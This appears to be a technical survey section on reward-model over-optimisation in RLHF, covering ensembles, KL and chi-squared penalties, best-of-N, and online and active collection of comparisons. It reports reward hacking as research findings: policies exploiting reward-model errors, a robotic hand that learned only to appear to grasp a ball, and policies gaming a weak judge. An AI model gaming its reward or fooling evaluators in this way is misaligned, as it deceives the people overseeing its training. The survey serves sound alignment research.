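Averaging an ensemble removes only the errors that its members do not share. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared, averaging five members reduces it to 0.6, and no number of members reduces it below 0.5. Taking the minimum or penalising variance is no better for detecting the shared error, because it causes no disagreement between members. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as the ensemble grows, training a policy on it approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors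 average out to zero, and that shared errors persist.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons all learn from any misleading answers in them. In the four-option example, five models fitted to the data would all learn from B's lucky win and would agree that A and B are the best options. Disagreement between seeds can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty that comes from having few comparisons.

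Ensemble members also share what they learned before they saw any comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then trained each one five times as a reward model for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and chatbot replies. Reward models that shared their pretraining with the one making the choice also tended to overrate its choices. Those with different pretraining rated the same choices much lower, and the gap remained with larger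 models.

Ensembles with different pretraining therefore did better than ensembles that differed only in later training, and both did better than single reward models. But pretraining five language models is too expensive for most teams. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum of the members' scores worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation, although the minimum had worked well for Coste and colleagues. The minimum makes sense only if all members use the same zero point. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

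Even in the ensembles with varied pretraining, the members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. All the members had learned from the same preference data, which apparently favoured these habits.

### Early stopping and a stronger penalty

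Limiting how far the policy moves is simpler and doesn't require estimating uncertainty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trained summarisation policies by DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, stopping after one pass through the data gave a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 38.0% after four passes. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the win rate was 14.7% after one pass.

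Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that a KL penalty works as a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues reply that the penalty is too weak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early, which fits that view.

The weakness shows up in the link between a reward model's average error and its error on the responses a new policy produces. Let ε be the root mean squared error over the reference policy's responses, and let

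C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y),

with y drawn from the new policy π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most √C · ε. C equals one plus twice the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues define it, so limiting this divergence limits the error directly.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is about 101, so the average error can be ten times ε. Best-of-200 has almost the same C, but its KL divergence is 4.3 nats.

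The two penalties also produce different policies. A response's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but linearly under a chi-squared penalty. If scores range from 0 to 10 and the penalty strength is 1, the policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before under the KL penalty, compared with up to 11 times under the chi-squared penalty.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and they also cap the resulting score gaps. They conclude that over-optimisation on a fixed data set comes from a fault in the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the comparisons. With their method, on the order of C/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of any chosen policy, where ε is now the permitted shortfall and C is calculated for that policy alone. DPO's requirement depends on the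 worst-covered policy it could produce. In one constructed problem with n comparisons, their method's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, while DPO's shrinks only like 1/log n, whatever the penalty strength. Halving the shortfall from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take 4,000 comparisons at the first rate and a million at the second.

That answer applies to policies the data cover reasonably well. If C is very large for every good policy, the comparisons lack the information, and no algorithm can supply it. The guarantee also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they prove that no method can achieve a similar guarantee for general preferences, which may include cycles.

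The experiment gives more modest support. The table shows win rates on summaries of forum posts.

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With each method at its best setting, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise. The new penalty's advantage is that a bad setting lowers performance much less. This helps when nobody can collect comparisons to tune the setting, but it does not show that the method learns more from the data than well-tuned DPO. The chi-squared version's performance also declined after four passes at the usual penalty strength. The ideal strength depends on the best policy's C, which a team cannot calculate from its data.

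### The dispute over best-of-N

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which determines both how many good responses the search finds and how many errors it can exploit. Huang, Block and colleagues argue that this makes it suboptimal, measuring success by average true reward. If ε is again the reward model's error, every method will, on some problems, fall short of a policy with coverage C by at least √C · ε/4. With the ideal N, best-of-N is guaranteed to fall short by at most order (C·ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and in the worst case its shortfall is at least of order ε^(2/3).

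If ε² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, halving the first shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and halving the second takes eight times as many.

Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty when choosing a response. The program draws N responses and weights each in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, giving zero weight to any that score below it. It then picks one at random according to these weights. A separate parameter controls caution, so drawing more responses only makes the program follow the intended distribution more closely. The method matches the √C · ε rate.

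The researchers tested the new method with 8,192 responses per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics problems with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned its caution parameter but held N fixed.

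Huang, Block and colleagues explain the close results by showing that best-of-N is near-optimal if the better policy makes no response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the original policy does. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers, where the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict with different measures. Block worked on both papers. The later one measures success by win rate, the chance that a response beats a random one from the reference policy. It describes the reward model by δ, the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order, with ties counting half. The shortfall in win rate is then at most of order

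N·δ + E,

apart from logarithmic factors. E is roughly the part of the better policy that one can't imitate by making responses at most N times as likely as before. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can do better than the best trade-off between these two terms for every problem, so a well-tuned N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are consistent because the worst cases for average reward involve rare responses of very high value, and missing those hardly changes how often a policy wins. Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate because comparisons are the only evidence about preferences, and they doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it gives. But win rate counts a slight loss and a disastrous one equally. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that opens with a refusal but then provides harmful instructions. It may beat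 a response that provides them directly, yet it is still unacceptable. Average reward is the better measure when a few very bad responses matter more than many slightly worse ones.

According to both papers, best-of-N exploits errors when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the N responses. The term N·δ becomes M·δ, and drawing more responses no longer does harm. If the reward model badly overrates one summary in 1,000, best-of-1,000 returns such a summary 63% of the time. Drawing 1,000 and picking at random from the top 20 (M = 50) returns one only about 5% of the time, much like best-of-50. Sriraman and Block also construct problems in which the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate is larger by any chosen factor.

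The remedy still requires choosing M. A team can estimate δ from held-out comparisons between the reference policy's responses, after allowing for label noise, but the bound is too pessimistic to settle the choice. If a reward model puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, M·δ reaches 1 at M = 10. The bound then guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Yet in Huang, Block and colleagues' tests, best-of-8,192 still raised accuracy substantially with the better reward models. The safe value of M depends on where the misordered pairs are, which δ doesn't measure.

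## Collecting new comparisons during optimisation

A team that can still pay for comparisons can collect them on the options the optimiser is currently choosing. Suppose again that one in every thousand of the reference policy's summaries has an oddity that the reward model overrates and readers dislike. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a summary, so the team needs about 50,000 comparisons to get 100 that do. If the team instead pairs each best-of-1,000 winner with an ordinary summary, 63% of the pairs include a summary with the oddity, and about 160 comparisons are enough.

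Under best-of-10, only about 1% of winners have the oddity, and the same method takes about 9,000 comparisons. But the oddity does little damage at N = 10. Comparisons of the optimiser's current outputs therefore reveal an error at a rate roughly proportional to the harm it is doing. Once the reward model has learned to score the oddity lower, optimisation starts to favour whatever the model overrates next, so the comparisons have to continue. Preferential Bayesian optimisation corrects its overestimates in the same way, one question at a time.

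### Comparisons spread through training

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together. During training, a program sent people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent attempts. People took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The reward model trained on all the answers collected so far, and the policy trained on the reward model's updated scores.

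| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, with some matching the true reward |
| Robot backflip | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Driving level with other cars | 1,300 | Stayed level for much of each game |

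The backflip took less than an hour of human time. In the Atari games, a set of human answers often worked about as well as a set of simulated answers that was 40% smaller. Each human result comes from a single run.

The researchers then repeated the robot and Atari tasks with simulated answers, all collected at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. An untrained player loses most points, so its clips probably contained very little evidence about winning them.

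In the main experiments, comparisons were collected at a rate inversely proportional to elapsed training time, so each doubling of that time added about the same number. This gave the policy a usable reward model early on and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

New comparisons can only cover behaviour that the policy produces. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, 500 at the start and the rest during training. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, the policy made no progress when trained on comparisons alone. It never produced anything much better than its usual play, so people had no useful comparisons to make. Starting with recordings of human play helped greatly in both games, and across the experiments it typically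 halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Relabelling in rounds

Language-model developers more often collect comparisons in rounds. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if their formula for reinforcement learning held in every round. Let d be the total distance from the reference policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and divide it into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), so k rounds gain

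R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Relabelling over k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gain from a single round. At the distance where the single-round gain peaks, two rounds produce 1.69 times that gain and four produce 2.39 times.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Keeping them constant presumably takes as many new comparisons in each round as in the first, so four rounds would need four times as many comparisons as one. Relabelling also does not change α, so any part of the search spent selecting random noise is still wasted. The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds, because log k has no upper limit, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

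Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these comparisons. A policy with 410 million parameters then trained against it for 6,000 steps, which was well past the peak in the first round.

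The first policy's gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although the gains flattened after about three rounds. A little over-optimisation remained at the end.

Some of this improvement came from having more data. The best version pooled all the comparisons so far, so its fourth reward model had four times as many as its first. But another version, which trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. This suggests that fresh comparisons help even when their number stays the same. A run with 4,000 comparisons, all between the original policy's responses, would separate the two effects.

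Training the reward model on old and new comparisons together worked better than using only the latest ones. In both versions, the policy restarted from its original state each round, so the reward model had to score ordinary responses correctly as well as heavily optimised ones.

Restarting was also the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped. Continuing this way can only work if each round stops before it seriously damages the policy.

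### Updating after every 64 comparisons

Google DeepMind researchers shortened the rounds to 64 comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 varied prompts. For each batch of 64 prompts, their program works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The program selects two of the 16, and a simulated labeller chooses between them.
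3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 new answers.
4. The policy takes a training step using the updated reward model. This step also uses responses to 64 further prompts, which need no labels.

The program selects the pair using an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the reward model's last-layer outputs. Each combines a trained part with a fixed random part, which keeps the networks' predictions different where there are few comparisons. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's size.

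Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first response, and the program selects the pair whose predictions vary most. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the program does not ask the labeller about a pair that the networks agree is a tie. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

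The policy's training step depends on p, the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats the one it is paired with. The step pushes the response's probability up or down with a strength of

p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. If p is 0.7 and ε is zero, the pushes on the two responses are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

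The nudge makes updates that raise a response's probability slightly stronger than updates that lower it. Without the nudge, the win rate rose and then collapsed late in training. Going back to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge. One plausible reason the nudge helps is that lowering a response's probability shifts probability to other texts, including ones that nobody has compared.

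With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the win rate that ordinary training reached with 200,000. Ordinary training first collected all its comparisons between the original policy's responses, then trained the reward model, and then trained the policy. Two intermediate versions also did much better than ordinary training. One updated after every batch but picked pairs at random, and the other retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons.

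Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons under their method would match a billion collected in the ordinary way, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to each method's win rates. The experiment used 200,000 comparisons, and they extended the ordinary method's curve to 5,000 times that number, so a small error in its slope would greatly change the projected gain.

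A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all the comparisons, with Bradley-Terry noise, and also judged the final policies. The tenfold saving therefore has the usual limits of a gold-model experiment. The simulation also left out the delays and fatigue of human labellers.

### Active selection against random pairs

The tenfold saving comes from both fresh responses and a better choice of pairs. Several other experiments test the choice of pairs separately, with mixed results.

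Christiano and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three networks and picked the pairs on which their predictions varied most, but in some tasks this did worse than picking at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same approach and went back to random pairs, because the ensemble brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. Liu and colleagues note that many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

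In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection in an online version of DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses for each new comparison. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy's output was most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs across policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's responses are already so informative that a random pair is nearly as good as a chosen one. They tested only one active method.

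Active selection did help with one fragile policy. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma trained on harmlessness comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, average accuracy barely changed. The effect was much smaller for stronger policies.

The same experiments show that fresh comparisons do not help if the labeller is poor. When a small, weak reward model labelled the comparisons, some policies won more than 90% of the contests it scored, while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%.

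*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings in a different setting. Thirty language models answered each prompt, a program picked two of the responses, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a policy by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for the policy and by RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Both measures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

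| How the program picked the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A small model's answer and a large model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The second and third rules come from research on duelling bandits, and both trained worse policies than random choice did. The third often paired two strong responses. This is sensible for finding the best response, but DPO also uses each comparison as a training example, and two similar responses provide little training signal. Pairs with a large gap also have more reliable labels. Selecting such pairs trained a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

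The method in the last row used no judge and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. It gave the highest policy score, so much of the benefit for DPO seems to come from the gap in quality between the answers rather than from the judge. For training a reward model, this method was much worse than random pairs. Active selection also saved fewer comparisons for reward models, needing about 40,000 to match the full data set without active selection.

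Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the simpler task of scoring a fixed list of 100 items. Their method, based on Swiss chess tournaments, pairs items over several rounds so that the predicted outcome is close to even. The next table lists its saving alongside the others.

| Work | Compared with | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
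| Asghari and colleagues | 200,000 on the original policy's responses | Under 10% |
| Melikidze and colleagues, policy | 60,000 random pairs | 8–17% |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | Full data set without active selection | About two-thirds |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | 17,500 random pairs from a fixed list | About 14% |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | No clear saving |
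| Ibarz and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | No saving |

None of the experiments that found large savings used comparisons made by people. The two studies with null results used random pairs of the current policy's outputs as the baseline, which is harder to beat than a fixed data set. A team that labels only its original policy's responses should therefore probably label responses from newer versions of the policy before considering a more elaborate way to choose pairs.

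### A guarantee that adapts to the problem

Most theoretical guarantees for active selection cover the worst case, so they do not show how many fewer comparisons an easier problem would need. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, proved a guarantee that depends on the specific problem. Their algorithm has a fixed pool of response pairs and must find the preferred response in every pair. The difference between the two responses' scores is a weighted sum of d known features.

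Common methods ask about the pair whose score gap is most uncertain. But a very uncertain gap may already be clearly positive, in which case another answer would not change the order. Zhao and Jun's simpler method ranks pairs by

margin of error − |estimated gap|,

which is positive only while the order is still in doubt.

Suppose each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and the score gap is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small number ε. Methods based on uncertainty alone keep collecting comparisons on every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons. Zhao and Jun's rule drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, their rule needs 200 comparisons and the uncertainty-based methods need 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

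A second, more complex method has the general guarantee. The main term in its bound is

ρ = the smallest possible value, over all ways of dividing the comparisons among the pairs, of the largest (variance of the estimated gap / gap²).

The variance here is what one comparison's worth of information would leave. Zhao and Jun also proved that no reliable method can use far fewer than ρ comparisons if the score gaps are not too large. Their proof requires an estimate from pairs chosen without regard to the answers, so at the end the program collects a second answer for every pair from its main phase, which roughly doubles the number of comparisons in that phase.

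In tests on recorded human preferences, the simpler method predicted choices more accurately than five alternatives. When the resulting reward models chose the best of eight responses, it also did better on average, but some confidence intervals included zero. An optimiser doesn't need every pair in the right order, and Zhao and Jun leave open how their guarantee relates to the quality of the final policy.

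### Optimism and caution

When no new comparisons are possible, a cautious optimiser lowers the scores of uncertain options. When people can still make new comparisons, there is a case for raising those scores. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to online DPO, calculated in nearly the same way as the penalty that cautious methods subtract. With the bonus, the policy keeps producing a promising kind of response even if that kind loses its first comparison by chance. If the response is bad, it soon loses more comparisons and its score falls. After the last comparison, nothing can correct an inflated score, so the optimiser should go back to lowering uncertain scores before the policy is put into use.

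### Delays and harder judgments

Online methods pause training while people label each batch of comparisons. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If each batch takes an hour to label, the total wait is 13 days, and if each takes a day, it is more than ten months. Larger batches reduce the delay but make the comparisons less up to date. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 in their tests because of labelling delays, although their theory has the program choose one pair at a time.

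If training doesn't wait for new comparisons, the people labelling may fall behind. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. One contractor didn't keep to the schedule, and this made a robot's progress irregular. Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous labelling also makes label quality harder to check.

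Reducing the number of comparisons can also cost more than it saves. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. With labour that cheap, a selection method that makes each cycle 20 times as long would lose money. It could still save money where each comparison takes an hour of a doctor's time.

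As the policy improves, its outputs can become harder to judge. Agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, for example, fell from 71% to 60% on optimised summaries. If every pair is equally hard, the factor (1 − 2p)² in the rule for noisy answers equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so it fell from 0.42 to 0.20. Each comparison then provided about half as much information, which offsets part of the advantage of using fresh outputs.

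Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. This would help only if people can spot a bad explanation more easily than a bad response.

Fresh comparisons can also make the reward model worse if the policy finds outputs that fool the people judging them. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Each new comparison in which people prefer such an output trains the reward model to score it higher.
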